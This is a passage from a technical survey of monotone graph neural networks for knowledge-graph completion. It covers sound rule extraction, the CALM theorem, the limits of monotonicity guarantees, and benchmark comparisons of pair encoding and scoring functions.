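- Likes(x) ∧ Series(x, y) ∧ Likes(y)

Only the last passes the test, so the rule we found by hand is the whole program.

When a scoring function predicts links, Morris and colleagues use rules with two separate trees, one around x and one around y. The rule P₁(x, y) ∧ U₁(x) → P₂(x, y) does not have this form. It is sound for the small network above only because the network follows a more general rule that does:

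U₁(x) ∧ P₁(z, y) ∧ U₁(z) → P₂(x, y)

Setting z to x gives back the rule we tested. A later section explains how the kinds of rule that trees leave out limit what these networks can learn.

### Why nobody lists all the rules

The candidate list is finite but enormous. Tena Cucala and colleagues bound the number of possible trees in their 2023 paper by

(c · 2^δ)^(f^d · (d + 1)!)

where c is the number of link colours, δ the number of unary predicates and d the depth. With two colours, two predicates, two layers and no list longer than two, f is 4 and the bound is 8⁹⁶, or about 5 × 10⁸⁶. This is an upper limit rather than a count, but real networks are much larger than this one.

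In practice, researchers look only for short rules. The 2022 algorithm runs the network once on every tree-like set of one or two conditions. Each fact in the output is the conclusion of a sound rule, so conclusions don't need to be tested one at a time. The algorithm also skips any rule that follows from a shorter one. If A(x) → B(x) is sound, for example, adding conditions to it gives nothing new. On the 2022 paper's benchmarks, short rules derived nearly everything the networks predicted. For datasets with many predicates, *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* checked only rules with one condition, because searching over pairs was intractable.

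To explain a single prediction, a user can skip the search and build the rule for that prediction from its maximums. Such a rule may contain irrelevant conditions, because the construction copies every unary fact about the nodes it keeps. If the reader had also marked Crime and Punishment as read, Read(y) would be among the conditions. The 2022 paper leaves open whether its explanations are minimal, but a user can shorten them by deleting a condition, running the soundness test again, and keeping the deletion if the rule still passes.

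### Why unlimited sums add no power

The construction for maximum networks keeps one neighbour for each maximum. No single neighbour determines a sum, and a million small contributions may together produce one prediction. Each Datalog rule has a fixed number of variables, so a sum network might seem to need infinitely many rules, one for each number of neighbours.

Adding up only the largest contributions from a node's neighbours can leave every prediction unchanged, because a prediction only requires the sum to reach a threshold. Suppose each neighbour that contributes anything adds at least 0.25, the bias is −2 and the threshold is 1. The neighbours must then contribute at least 3 in total. Any 12 contributing neighbours do, but 11 might supply only 2.75. If the network sums only the 12 largest contributions, a node with 12 or fewer contributing neighbours gets the same number as before.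 A node with more still reaches the threshold, and the dropped contributions could only have raised its number further.

Tena Cucala and colleagues call this number the capacity of the layer. In their 2023 argument, they have to address whether a smallest contribution exists and what happens in the layers below the last one.

The paper proves that each number in the network has only finitely many possible values below any given limit, so a neighbour's non-zero number can't be arbitrarily close to 0. If it could, no fixed count of neighbours would be enough. The inputs are 0 or 1. In the next layer, every non-zero term adds at least some fixed amount, so only a limited number of these terms fit below the limit, and each has finitely many possible values. The same reasoning applies to each later layer. For example, a layer with weights of 0.5 and a bias of −1 can only produce 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5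 and so on, so its smallest non-zero value is 0.5.

The capacities come from working backwards through the layers. Each layer has a target α, which for the last layer is the classification threshold. Let β be the smallest whole number that the activation function σ turns into at least α. Let b be the smallest bias in the layer, w the smallest non-zero weight, and ε the smallest non-zero number that can arrive from the layer before. The capacity is

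C = (β − b) / (w · ε), rounded up

and the target for the layer below is (β − b) / w. A single number that reaches this target is enough on its own to bring the layer above to its target. The table works this out for a two-layer ReLU network whose last layer is the one in the example.

| | Last layer | First layer |
|---|---|---|
| Target α | 1 | 6 |
| β | 1 | 6 |
| Smallest bias b | −2 | −1 |
| Smallest non-zero weight w | 0.5 | 0.5 |
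| Smallest non-zero input ε | 0.5 | 1 |
| Capacity C | 3 / 0.25 = 12 | 7 / 0.5 = 14 |

The first layer's target is 6 because 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1, so one neighbour with the number 6 determines the prediction by itself. The first layer's numbers therefore need to be exact only when they are below 6.

The proof compares the original network with a truncated one that sums only the C largest numbers in each layer. It shows that for every node, position and layer, either both networks compute the same number or both numbers are at least the layer's target. This holds for the inputs because they are identical. Suppose that two numbers in a later layer differ. If a number from the layer below also differs, then by the claim for that layer it reached its target in both networks, which is enough for the current layer's numbers to reach theirs. Otherwise, the truncated network dropped some non-zero neighbours.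 It then kept C others that are also non-zero, which are enough to reach the target. In the last layer the target is the classification threshold, so the two networks make the same predictions.

The sigmoid doesn't fit this argument, because a target of 6 would have no β.

Once the sums are limited, constructing the rules works much as it did for the maximum. The trees may have more children, with f multiplied by the largest capacity in the network, and they may contain inequalities that keep the children of a variable different. A condition such as "at least 12 different neighbours" then needs 12 variables. Unlimited sums thus let a monotone network count, but only up to a limit fixed by its weights. The program is computable in principle. The paper gives a procedure that finds ε by listing a layer's possible values in increasing order. It does not analyse how long this takes, and it leaves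 a practical extraction method to later work.

Morris and colleagues extend the argument to scoring functions that multiply the numbers of two nodes using non-negative weights. The last layer's target is then a number large enough to push the score over its threshold even when the other factors have their smallest possible nonzero values. For maximum networks, their equivalence result covers every scoring function that never falls when its inputs rise.

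### Rule learners whose rules disagreed with the model

Researchers had extracted rules from neural models before, usually without proving that the rules matched the model. Two well-known systems, Neural-LP and its successor DRUM, learn chain rules, whose conditions form a path from x to y:

contact(x, z) ∧ diagnose(z, y) → diagnose(x, y)

DRUM learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each predicate at each step of a path. To score a possible fact about two constants, it multiplies the weights along every path between them and adds up the products. It predicts the fact if the total exceeds a threshold. To extract rules, it multiplies the weights for each chain rule and keeps the rules whose product exceeds a cutoff. *DRUM* (2019) evaluated the extracted rules by asking people to go down a ranked list and mark the first rule that looked wrong to them. This measures whether the rules are true of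 the world, but a model's predictions can completely contradict a rule that people find convincing.

*Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) proved that the rules extracted from Neural-LP can be both unsound and incomplete. *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) found the same for DRUM and traced the problem to counting. In its example, the chain rule above has weight 1 and the model's threshold is 1.5. One contact with flu gives Alice a score of 1, and two give a score of 2, so the model diagnoses flu only after two such contacts. No extraction cutoff gives the right rules for this model. A cutoff below 1 keeps the chain rule, which is unsound because it diagnoses flu after a single contact. A higher cutoff drops the rule and leaves the diagnosis after two contacts unexplained.

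DRUM is monotone under fact addition because its weights are never negative and added facts only add paths. The mistake was to describe the model's counting with rules that cannot count. Setting the cutoff at the model's threshold or above guarantees sound rules, but when Wang and colleagues set it at the threshold, the rules derived less than 7% of the model's predictions on their benchmarks.

They offer several repairs. The most general one adds inequalities, which in the example give the correct rule:

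contact(x, z₁) ∧ diagnose(z₁, y) ∧ contact(x, z₂) ∧ diagnose(z₂, y) ∧ z₁ ≠ z₂ → diagnose(x, y)

As with sum networks, each rule needs to count only up to a fixed limit. The limit here is two, because two paths alone exceed the threshold. The extracted program is equivalent to the model, but it has too many combinations to compute in practice. A faster method extracts only sound rules that together explain all predictions on one given dataset. It took under three minutes on each benchmark, but its rules may miss predictions on other data.

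The remaining repairs change the model so that it no longer counts. The simplest version, MMDRUM, replaces every sum with a maximum, and the chain rules whose weight exceeds the threshold then form a program equivalent to the model. MMDRUM can't express a rule that combines two paths, such as one that infers citizenship from being born in a country and also living there. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was lower than DRUM's on one version of the WordNet benchmark, a graph of relations between words (61.8% against 75.6%), but higher on a dataset of family relations (93.1% against 89.4%). The 2022 work on faithful rule learning likewise modified Neural-LP to make its rules sound and complete, and reported accuracy comparable to the original model's on several benchmarks.

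At least one newer system lacks such guarantees. *GLIDR* (2025) presents a learner whose rules can have conditions that form general graphs instead of chains. The learner extracts these rules with heuristics that keep the most heavily weighted predicates, but no single heuristic worked best for all rules. One extracted rule for "niece" mixed the conditions for an uncle's niece with those for an aunt's.

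## What a user of a monotone model can and cannot rely on

Suppose a bookshop runs a monotone network M on a knowledge graph that its staff and suppliers keep extending. If D ⊆ D′, then M(D) ⊆ M(D′), so adding facts never removes a prediction, and the shop can act on one before the data are complete. This guarantee no longer holds if someone deletes a fact, retrains the network or ranks the predictions. Monotonicity also doesn't guarantee that a prediction is true.

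### Predictions from partial data

If M recommends The Idiot when the shop has loaded only Dostoevsky's novels, it will still do so once the other authors are in. The same holds for two branches with different parts of the data, D₁ and D₂. Whatever either branch predicts also follows from the combined data:

M(D₁) ∪ M(D₂) ⊆ M(D₁ ∪ D₂)

The combined data may produce predictions that neither branch's data produces alone. If one branch has data on who wrote the novels and the other on which ones the reader likes, neither can recommend The Idiot from its own data. Partial data may therefore yield only some of the predictions, but the shop never has to withdraw any of them when the rest of the data arrives.

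The set of facts that a monotone model M predicts from a dataset D, written M(D), resembles the certain answers to a query over open-world data. *Querying Incomplete Data over Extended ER Schemata* (2010) defines these as the answers that are true in every database that contains the known one and satisfies its constraints. Similarly, M(D) is exactly the set of facts that M predicts from every dataset containing D, with no constraints on those datasets. M predicts each fact in M(D) from all of them because it is monotone, and it predicts no other fact from all of them because D is one of them. The predictions in M(D) are certain only in the sense that M will still make them when facts are added to D, so they can be false.

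### The facts behind a prediction

A support for a prediction is a set of facts that is sufficient on its own for M to make that prediction. It is minimal if every fact in it is necessary. For Recommend(The Idiot), the three facts about Dostoevsky's novels form a minimal support. *Shapley Value Computation in Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2024) notes that a monotone yes-or-no query holds exactly when the data contain a minimal support for it. The three facts therefore remain sufficient for the recommendation, whatever other facts the shop adds.

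The shop can find a minimal support much as it would shorten an extracted rule, by removing facts one at a time and putting a fact back only if the prediction disappears without it. One pass is enough, because if M's prediction requires a fact when many others are present, it also requires that fact when fewer are present.

A prediction may have several minimal supports. For example, if the reader also likes Demons, the two facts about Demons can replace the two about Crime and Punishment. *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* (2026) proves that two Datalog programs that give the same answers to a query have the same minimal supports, even if their rules differ. Replacing a network with an equivalent program therefore leaves the minimal supports unchanged. The paper also gives a case where one conclusion has infinitely many derivations but only one minimal support.

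### Feeding predictions back in

Some predictions need more than one round. A network might recommend a sequel only if the data already recommend the first volume. The shop can add M's predictions to the data and run M again, which amounts to repeating the step

F(X) = X ∪ M(X)

starting from X = D. The set never shrinks, and it can't grow forever, because M predicts only facts about constants in its input. With n constants, u unary predicates and b binary ones, there are un + bn² possible facts. The process therefore stops at a set P for which F(P) = P, known as a fixed point.

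P is the smallest fixed point that contains D. Let E be any set that contains D and all of its own predictions, so M(E) ⊆ E. The process starts with D, which is inside E. If the current set X is inside E, then M(X) ⊆ M(E) ⊆ E by monotonicity, so whatever the shop adds next is inside E too. The final set P is therefore inside E.

This argument still works if the shop adds only some of the available predictions at each step, as long as it continues until none are left. Suppose two employees add predictions in different orders and finish with P and Q. Both sets contain D and all their own predictions, so P ⊆ Q and Q ⊆ P, which means P = Q. Facts that arrive halfway through lead to the same result as if they had been there from the start. Apt proves the general version in *The Rough Guide to Constraint Propagation*, for any finite collection of monotone functions that never shrink their input,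 on a finite ordered set. The shop can therefore alternate between several monotone networks and its own Datalog rules in any order.

If rules contain "not", the final set can depend on the order in which the shop applies them. Suppose one rule recommends The Idiot unless the data contain a recommendation for War and Peace, and another recommends War and Peace unless the data contain one for The Idiot. Whichever rule the shop applies first blocks the other.

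Users don't need to repeat the soundness test for later rounds. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* proves that if a rule is sound for one round of a network, k rounds of the rule derive only facts that k rounds of the network predict. However, a false prediction can lead to more false predictions in later rounds, because even a prediction whose score barely reached the threshold enters the next round as a full 1, just like a fact that an employee typed in.

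### Running the model on several machines

Order matters most when the data sit on several machines that exchange messages over an unreliable network. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) states that a program has a consistent, coordination-free distributed implementation if and only if it is monotone. Coordination here means machines waiting for one another to agree. Joseph Hellerstein, a database researcher, conjectured this result in 2010, and it is now known as the CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity".

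They illustrate it with two tasks. Transactions in a database are deadlocked if each waits for the next in a circle. A machine that finds such a circle can report it at once, because learning about more waiting transactions cannot break the circle. Garbage collection frees the memory of objects that no chain of references reaches. A machine that finds no chain to an object must wait before freeing it, since another machine may hold a reference that completes one.

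Ameloot, Neven and Van den Bussche (2010), in *Relational transducers for declarative networking*, gave the first formal proof. In their model, every machine runs the same program on its share of the data. Messages may arrive in any order and after any delay, but they all arrive eventually, and no machine can retract an output. The theorem depends on two definitions:

- A program computes a query Q consistently if the machines together output exactly Q(D), however the network connects them, however the data D are split and whatever order the messages arrive in.
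- A program is coordination-free if, for every dataset and network, at least one split of the data lets the machines produce the whole answer without reading any messages.

Ameloot and colleagues prove that a coordination-free program can compute Q consistently exactly when Q is monotone.

For a monotone query Q, each machine forwards every fact it has and keeps applying Q to the facts it has received so far. Monotonicity ensures that everything a machine outputs belongs to the final answer. Since every fact eventually reaches every machine, the output eventually includes the whole answer.

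For the other direction, suppose D ⊆ D′ and t is in Q(D). On some split of D, a machine outputs t without reading a message. We can split D′ so that this machine gets the same facts as before and a different machine gets the extra facts. The first machine cannot detect the change, so it can output t as before, and it cannot retract t afterward. A consistent program outputs only correct answers, so t must also be in Q(D′).

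Machines still have to exchange facts on most splits of the data, but the theorem guarantees that they never have to wait for confirmation that no more are coming. A query that checks whether a set is empty does need this confirmation, even when all the data is on one machine. The theorem also does not guarantee quick answers. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) defines consistency as the existence of a common state that all runs can still reach, which does not guarantee that a given system reaches it.

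The "only if" half also depends on what information the machines have. *Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness* (Zinn, 2012) lets each machine check whether a given fact would be stored on it. The machine responsible for Read(The Idiot) can then determine from its own data that the fact is absent, so some queries with "not" no longer need coordination. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) shows that the "only if" half also fails in a setting where machines work in synchronised rounds and broadcast their messages.

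The bookshop needs only the "if" half. Its branches can run M on whatever facts have reached them and publish the predictions immediately.

### False facts, deletions and contradictions

Monotonicity also preserves predictions based on false facts. If a supplier enters Author(Dostoevsky, War and Peace) by mistake, the shop recommends War and Peace to a reader who likes Crime and Punishment. Adding the correct fact, Author(Tolstoy, War and Peace), does not remove the recommendation, because the false fact still supports it. Someone has to find and delete the false fact.

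The guarantee doesn't cover deleted facts. If the shop removes Likes(Crime and Punishment) from the original three facts, the recommendation of The Idiot disappears. It would survive if the reader also liked Demons, since a prediction survives a deletion exactly when at least one of its minimal supports remains intact. Deleting facts can't create predictions, so the shop only has to recheck the ones it already has. Correcting a fact means deleting one and adding another, so it may remove some predictions and create others.

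Deleting a fact is harder if the shop has added the model's predictions to its data. The recommendation of The Idiot stays in the data after the fact that led to it is deleted, and it may support further predictions. The safe course is to store predictions separately from entered facts and, after a deletion, to discard all the predictions and run the process again.

Some distributed systems record deletions as additions. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe an Amazon shopping cart that stores added items in one set and removed items in another. Both sets only grow, but the cart's contents are the difference between them, which is not monotone, so checkout still needed coordination in that design. Similarly, marking a false fact as deleted would have no effect on M unless the shop filtered out the marked facts before running M.

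A monotone model also cannot weigh conflicting evidence. Suppose one source leads the model to predict that Dostoevsky was born in Moscow, which is true, and another leads it to predict St Petersburg, where he died. Given both sources, the model predicts both birthplaces, and further evidence for Moscow cannot remove the prediction of St Petersburg. A user can add a rule that keeps only one birthplace, but the resulting system is no longer monotone.

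A single added fact can produce any number of new predictions. For example, adding Likes(War and Peace) can trigger a recommendation for every other book by Tolstoy in the catalogue. In a sum network, scores also tend to rise as nodes gain neighbours, so a threshold that worked well on a small graph may let through far too many predictions on a large one.

The guarantees don't carry over when a model is retrained, because the proof compares two datasets under the same weights and threshold. Suppose retraining changes the bias in the boxed-set network with maximum aggregation from −1 to −2. A liked book with a liked neighbour now gets ReLU(1 + 1 − 2) = 0 instead of 1 and loses its BoxSet prediction, although both versions are monotone. A new version of the same network certainly keeps the old predictions if none of its weights or biases are lower and its threshold is no higher, but ordinary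 training doesn't ensure this. New predicates also require a new network.

### Scores, ranks and normalisation

Morris and colleagues prove their guarantee for link prediction for scores compared with a fixed threshold, not for the order of the candidates. Suppose the threshold is 0.55 and two books score 0.60 and 0.50. After the shop adds some facts, the scores rise to 0.65 and 0.90. The first book is still above the threshold, but it now ranks below the second.

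| | Score before | Score after | Predicted before | Predicted after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book A | 0.60 | 0.65 | yes | yes | 1 | 2 |
| Book B | 0.50 | 0.90 | no | yes | 2 | 1 |

Neither score has fallen and M still predicts book A, but a website that shows only the top recommendation will now show book B instead. Two branches with different data may also show different books. Hellerstein's 2026 version of the CALM theorem covers any function between ordered sets, so it applies to scores as well as to sets of facts. Branches can publish rising scores without coordination, but they must coordinate to publish a final choice of the best book.

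Normalising scores across candidates can remove a prediction even at a fixed threshold. Softmax, the usual method, turns scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(sᵢ) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

If two candidates have scores 1 and 0, softmax gives the first one 0.73. If added facts raise the second score to 2, the first candidate gets only 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the model no longer predicts it, although its own score hasn't changed. Every method that makes the candidates' values add up to 1 has this problem, because one value can rise only if another falls. The sigmoid computes each candidate's value from its own score alone, so the first candidate gets 0.73 in both cases.

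Computer arithmetic can also break the guarantee. Mikaitis (2023), in *Monotonicity of Multi-Term Floating-Point Adders*, used the matrix unit of an NVIDIA A100 AI processor to add eight 1s to a large number. The result was 33,554,436 when the large number was 33,554,430, but 33,554,432 when it was 33,554,432. Raising one term by 2 had lowered the sum by 4. The unit lines up all the terms with the largest one and cuts off the digits that don't fit, and with the slightly larger number it cut off the 1s entirely. Mikaitis proves that adding the numbers two at a time, with rounding after each step, avoids the problem. In a monotone network, such an error can remove a prediction only if the score is very close to the threshold.

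### Persistence, soundness and truth

Three claims about a prediction are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Example | What establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction persists | M will still recommend The Idiot after any facts are added | The restrictions on M's weights and functions |
| The rule is sound for M | M recommends every book by the author of a book the reader likes | The soundness test |
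| The prediction is true | The reader will enjoy The Idiot | Evidence about the reader |

A prediction can persist when facts are added even if a plausible explanation of it is unsound. For example, an employee who sees Author(Dostoevsky, The Idiot) and Recommend(The Idiot) might guess that M recommends every book with a known author. This rule fails the soundness test because M predicts nothing from Author(a, b) alone. A support is a better starting point for finding a sound rule. If M is a maximum network, replacing each constant in the support with a different variable gives a sound rule. This also works for a sum network if the rule requires the variables to have different values.

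If a rule is sound for a network, the network keeps predicting the rule's conclusions when facts are added, even if the network is unconstrained, because the rule still matches the same facts. The network's other predictions may disappear.

Neither persistence nor soundness makes a prediction true. Tena Cucala and colleagues suggest in their 2022 paper that proofs in Datalog can help users trust a system's predictions. Such a proof helps a user find mistakes, but a sound rule can be false. Some of the sound rules that researchers have found in trained models make no sense, as a later section describes. Finding out how often a network's predictions are true requires comparing them with known facts that the network has not seen.

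## Predicting missing links with monotone networks, and how accurate they are

Completion benchmarks mostly test whether a model can predict missing links, such as Author(Dostoevsky, The Idiot). The layers of a graph neural network change only the numbers at the nodes, so if each node stands for one thing, the network by itself can add a new label, such as Recommend(The Idiot), but not a new link.

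Researchers have used monotone networks to predict links in two ways. One is pair encoding, which gives each linked pair of things its own node and represents the link as a label on that node. The other is a scoring function, which can rate a possible link between any two nodes.

### A node for each linked pair

Tena Cucala and colleagues introduced pair encoding for monotone networks in a 2022 paper. For the three facts about Dostoevsky's novels, it creates three nodes for the constants and four for the linked pairs. The pair nodes are (Dostoevsky, The Idiot), (The Idiot, Dostoevsky) and the corresponding two for Crime and Punishment. No fact contains both novels, so they have no pair node.

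Each node's list has one position for every predicate, unary or binary. The fact Author(Dostoevsky, The Idiot) becomes a 1 in the Author position at the node (Dostoevsky, The Idiot). The edges of the encoded graph no longer stand for predicates. They have four colours, which show how the nodes are related:

| Colour | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | a pair and its first member | (Dostoevsky, The Idiot) and Dostoevsky |
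| c₂ | a pair and its second member | (Dostoevsky, The Idiot) and The Idiot |
| c₃ | a pair and the reversed pair | (Dostoevsky, The Idiot) and (The Idiot, Dostoevsky) |
| c₄ | two things that share a fact | Dostoevsky and The Idiot |

One layer is enough for the network to learn that every Author link implies a WrittenBy link in the other direction. Each pair node copies the Author number of its c₃ neighbour into its own WrittenBy number, using weight 1 and bias 0. The node (The Idiot, Dostoevsky) then gets a 1, which decodes to WrittenBy(The Idiot, Dostoevsky).

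The network can't predict SameAuthor(Crime and Punishment, The Idiot), because no node represents that pair of books. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that, in the equivalent program, every rule that concludes R(x, y) has at least one condition that links x and y directly. The network's recall, the share of missing facts that it predicts, therefore can't exceed the share of missing facts whose two things are already directly linked. The same restriction rules out transitivity, which a later section covers.

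Tena Cucala and colleagues describe an obvious fix in their 2023 paper, which is to create a node for every pair of constants, linked or not. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of constants. A graph with 10,000 constants would need 100 million pair nodes, and the network would have to update all of them in every layer.

The guarantee also depends on how pair nodes are labelled. In 2023, Tena Cucala and colleagues wrote several encodings as rules and found that one of them needs "not". This encoding comes from k-GNNs, an earlier family of networks that works on groups of nodes, and it can label a pair as unlinked. Adding a link between the pair removes that label, which breaks the guarantee. The 2022 encoding needs no such label, and Morris and Horrocks still used it for link prediction in 2025.

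### Tests on 12 benchmarks

The 2022 experiments used three datasets, with four versions of each. FB15K-237 comes from Freebase, WN18RR from WordNet, and NELL-995 from a system that extracts facts from web pages. The test graphs may contain things that are not in the training data, so a network can't succeed by memorising facts about particular people or places.

Tena Cucala and colleagues hid a tenth of the training facts and trained two-layer networks with maximum aggregation to recover them. Training on a laptop took between 5 minutes and 12.5 hours. To test the systems, they removed some true facts from each test graph, mixed them with an equal number of random false ones, and had each system classify them all. A system that rejects everything gets 50% accuracy.

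They compared the network with DRUM, the neural rule learner described in the section on extracting rules, and with AnyBURL, which does not train a neural network. AnyBURL samples paths in the training graph, turns them into rules with confidence scores, and combines the scores of all rules that derive a fact. The table gives percentages, and its last column comes from a second test in which every missing fact was about a pair that was already linked.

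| Benchmark | AnyBURL accuracy | DRUM accuracy | Monotone network accuracy | Its precision | Its recall | Its recall on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 v1 | 62.9 | 65.9 | 66.1 | 98.5 | 32.7 | 74.0 |
| FB15K-237 v2 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 70.5 | 99.5 | 41.2 | 70.0 |
| FB15K-237 v3 | 71.2 | 68.8 | 67.1 | 99.0 | 34.6 | 72.6 |
| FB15K-237 v4 | 73.0 | 68.2 | 67.5 | 99.4 | 35.1 | 79.7 |
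| NELL-995 v1 | 87.5 | 58.5 | 88.5 | 96.4 | 80.0 | 98.8 |
| NELL-995 v2 | 76.6 | 65.7 | 74.2 | 100.0 | 48.3 | 57.3 |
| NELL-995 v3 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 77.6 | 100.0 | 55.3 | 71.1 |
| NELL-995 v4 | 72.2 | 60.1 | 78.5 | 99.5 | 57.2 | 62.4 |
| WN18RR v1 | 79.0 | 85.9 | 81.4 | 100.0 | 62.8 | 100.0 |
| WN18RR v2 | 87.9 | 83.6 | 80.4 | 100.0 | 60.8 | 98.0 |
| WN18RR v3 | 74.1 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 100.0 | 28.3 | 98.9 |
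| WN18RR v4 | 85.8 | 82.2 | 79.0 | 100.0 | 58.0 | 99.0 |

The monotone network had the highest accuracy on four benchmarks, three of them versions of NELL-995. AnyBURL was the most accurate on six and DRUM on two. The network's precision, the share of its predictions that are true, was at least 96.4% on every benchmark. Its weakness was recall, the share of missing facts it found, which was only 32.7% on FB15K-237 v1.

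The second test supports the explanation that unlinked pairs caused most of the misses. Recall rose on every benchmark, to 74.0% on FB15K-237 v1 and from 28.3% to 98.9% on WN18RR v3. Tena Cucala and colleagues left AnyBURL and DRUM out of this comparison because the restriction gives their network an unfair advantage.

Precision fell in the second test, to 95.5% on FB15K-237 v1 and 78.5% on NELL-995 v4. On NELL-995 v2 and v4, this loss outweighed the gain in recall, so accuracy fell too. Pair encoding probably accounts for some of the near-perfect precision in the original test. Two things picked at random are rarely linked, and the network, whatever its weights, rejects any fact about an unlinked pair, true or false.

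### The rules behind the 2022 predictions

The number of short sound rules that Tena Cucala and colleagues extracted varied widely between networks. The network for FB15K-237 v4 had 8,464 rules with one condition and 82,003 with two, while the one for WN18RR v1 had 19 with one condition and 3 with two. Those 22 rules found 61.7% of the missing facts, compared with 62.8% for the network itself. Across the 12 benchmarks, using the short rules in place of the network lowered recall by an average of 1.6 percentage points.

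Many of the rules are sensible:

- sibling(y, x) → sibling(x, y)
- areaHasCapital(y, x) → capitalOfArea(x, y)
- athleteLedSportsTeam(x, y) → athletePlayedForTeam(x, y)

Each of these rules has a condition that links x and y, as pair encoding requires. Most of AnyBURL's rules have other shapes. On FB15K-237 v1 it produced 2,812 rules, of which 252 were tree-like, and only 72 of those 252 were sound for the network. Yet for 1,371 of the 2,812 rules, the network also predicted everything the rule derived from the test graph. The two systems therefore agreed on many predictions, although few of AnyBURL's rules hold for the network on every dataset.

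### Scoring any two nodes

A scoring function lets the model predict links between any two things, not only pairs that are already linked. Morris and colleagues return to the simple encoding with one node per thing and run the network as usual. For each predicate R and each pair of things, they compute a score f(R, p, q), where p is the first thing's final list of numbers and q is the second's. The model predicts the link if the score reaches a threshold. *Crime and Punishment* and *The Idiot* can get a SameAuthor link because each has its own list of numbers.

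The combined model is monotone only if the scoring function preserves the order of its inputs. Morris and colleagues call f monotonically increasing if, for every predicate R,

0 ≤ p ≤ p′ and 0 ≤ q ≤ q′ imply f(R, p, q) ≤ f(R, p′, q′)

where the inequalities between lists hold position by position. Negative numbers don't matter here because a monotone network never outputs any.

TransE, a well-known scoring function, can't satisfy this condition. It gives each predicate R a list r and computes

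f(R, p, q) = −‖p + r − q‖

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The idea is that adding r to the first thing's list should lead to the second thing's list. The score is 0 for an exact hit and negative for a miss. Take lists with a single number, and let r = 1, p = 1 and q = 2. The score is −|1 + 1 − 2| = 0, the best possible. If an added fact raises p to 3, the score falls to −|3 + 1 − 2| = −2, and the link may disappear.

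No other choice of r avoids this. If q = 0 and p is large enough to make p + r positive, the score is −(p + r), which falls whenever p rises. With longer lists, the same happens in each position. Every scoring function based on distance has this problem, because raising a number can increase the distance to the target.

RESCAL multiplies instead. It gives each predicate a matrix M and computes

f(R, p, q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ · Mᵢⱼ · qⱼ

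If M has no negative entries, each term is a product of three non-negative numbers, so raising p or q can't lower the score. DistMult is the special case in which only the diagonal entries mᵢ = Mᵢᵢ may differ from 0:

f(R, p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · mᵢ · qᵢ

DistMult has fewer weights to learn, but it gives a link and its reverse the same score, so it can't predict one without the other. Suppose Dostoevsky has the list (1, 0) and The Idiot has (0, 1). For the predicate Author, RESCAL can set M₁₂ = 1 and every other entry to 0. Author(Dostoevsky, The Idiot) then scores 1 and Author(The Idiot, Dostoevsky) scores 0. DistMult gives both links a score of 0, whatever its weights.

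Some scoring functions, such as ComplEx, would lose too much if made monotone. The ComplEx formula uses complex numbers and has four terms, one with a minus sign. Removing that term means setting one of its factors to 0, which also removes a second term. Morris and colleagues considered the result too limited to use.

A monotone maximum or sum network combined with a monotonically increasing scoring function is provably monotone under fact addition. Added facts can't lower any node's final numbers, so they can't lower the scores either.

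The model can now score unlinked pairs, but it can no longer directly use the links between the two items in a pair. It computes each item's list separately, and neither list records which author a novel has. If Crime and Punishment and War and Peace have the same pattern of links around them, they get the same list. The model then can't predict SameAuthor for Dostoevsky's two novels without also predicting it for a novel by Dostoevsky and one by Tolstoy. The section on what monotone networks cannot express discusses this limit further.

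### Standard and monotone networks compared

Morris and colleagues trained each combination of network and scoring function twice, once without restrictions ("standard") and once with non-negative weights ("monotone"). The scoring functions were RESCAL, DistMult, TuckER and NAM. TuckER works like RESCAL but builds the matrices of all predicates from one shared table of weights. NAM passes the first thing's list through a deep neural network and multiplies the result by the second thing's list.

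Three of the datasets are the v1 benchmarks from the 2022 tests. The others extend WordNet data using LogInfer, a framework that applies chosen rules to a dataset and adds the conclusions to it. WN-hier contains conclusions of rules of the form R(x, y) → S(x, y), and WN-sym contains conclusions of rules of the form R(x, y) → R(y, x). None of the datasets has unary facts, so every node starts with the same number and the predictions depend only on the pattern of links.

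The table gives the accuracy, in percent and averaged over five training runs, of networks with maximum aggregation. Each cell gives the standard network's accuracy first, then the monotone network's.

| Dataset | RESCAL | DistMult | TuckER | NAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 v1 | 58.8 → 91.0 | 55.6 → 81.9 | 54.4 → 90.5 | 60.5 → 64.0 |
| NELL-995 v1 | 58.9 → 70.6 | 57.7 → 65.5 | 55.5 → 76.8 | 65.5 → 53.2 |
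| WN18RR v1 | 91.5 → 95.8 | 89.8 → 91.5 | 91.8 → 92.7 | 78.6 → 74.7 |
| WN-hier | 92.7 → 88.6 | 89.9 → 85.1 | 93.0 → 87.5 | 92.1 → 67.9 |
| WN-sym | 96.1 → 94.3 | 96.6 → 92.3 | 96.2 → 91.3 | 95.7 → 72.2 |

The monotone networks with RESCAL, DistMult and TuckER did better on all three standard benchmarks but worse on both LogInfer datasets. The constraint reduced NAM's accuracy the most, by more than 20 points on each LogInfer dataset. On a sixth dataset, whose rules have exceptions, RESCAL fell from 78.0% to 73.2%, a drop discussed in the section on unconstrained networks.

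The gain of 32 points on FB15K-237 v1 reflects the standard network's behavior as much as the effect of the constraint. The standard RESCAL network accepted 96.5% of the true test facts but also about 79% of the false ones, while the monotone network accepted 84.9% of the true facts and 3% of the false ones. Yet the standard network was much better at ranking true facts above false ones on the validation set, which Morris and colleagues used to choose the thresholds. The area under its precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, was 0.96 on that set, against 0.61 for the monotone network. The standard network had the larger area in 22 of the 24 comparisons that used maximum aggregation.

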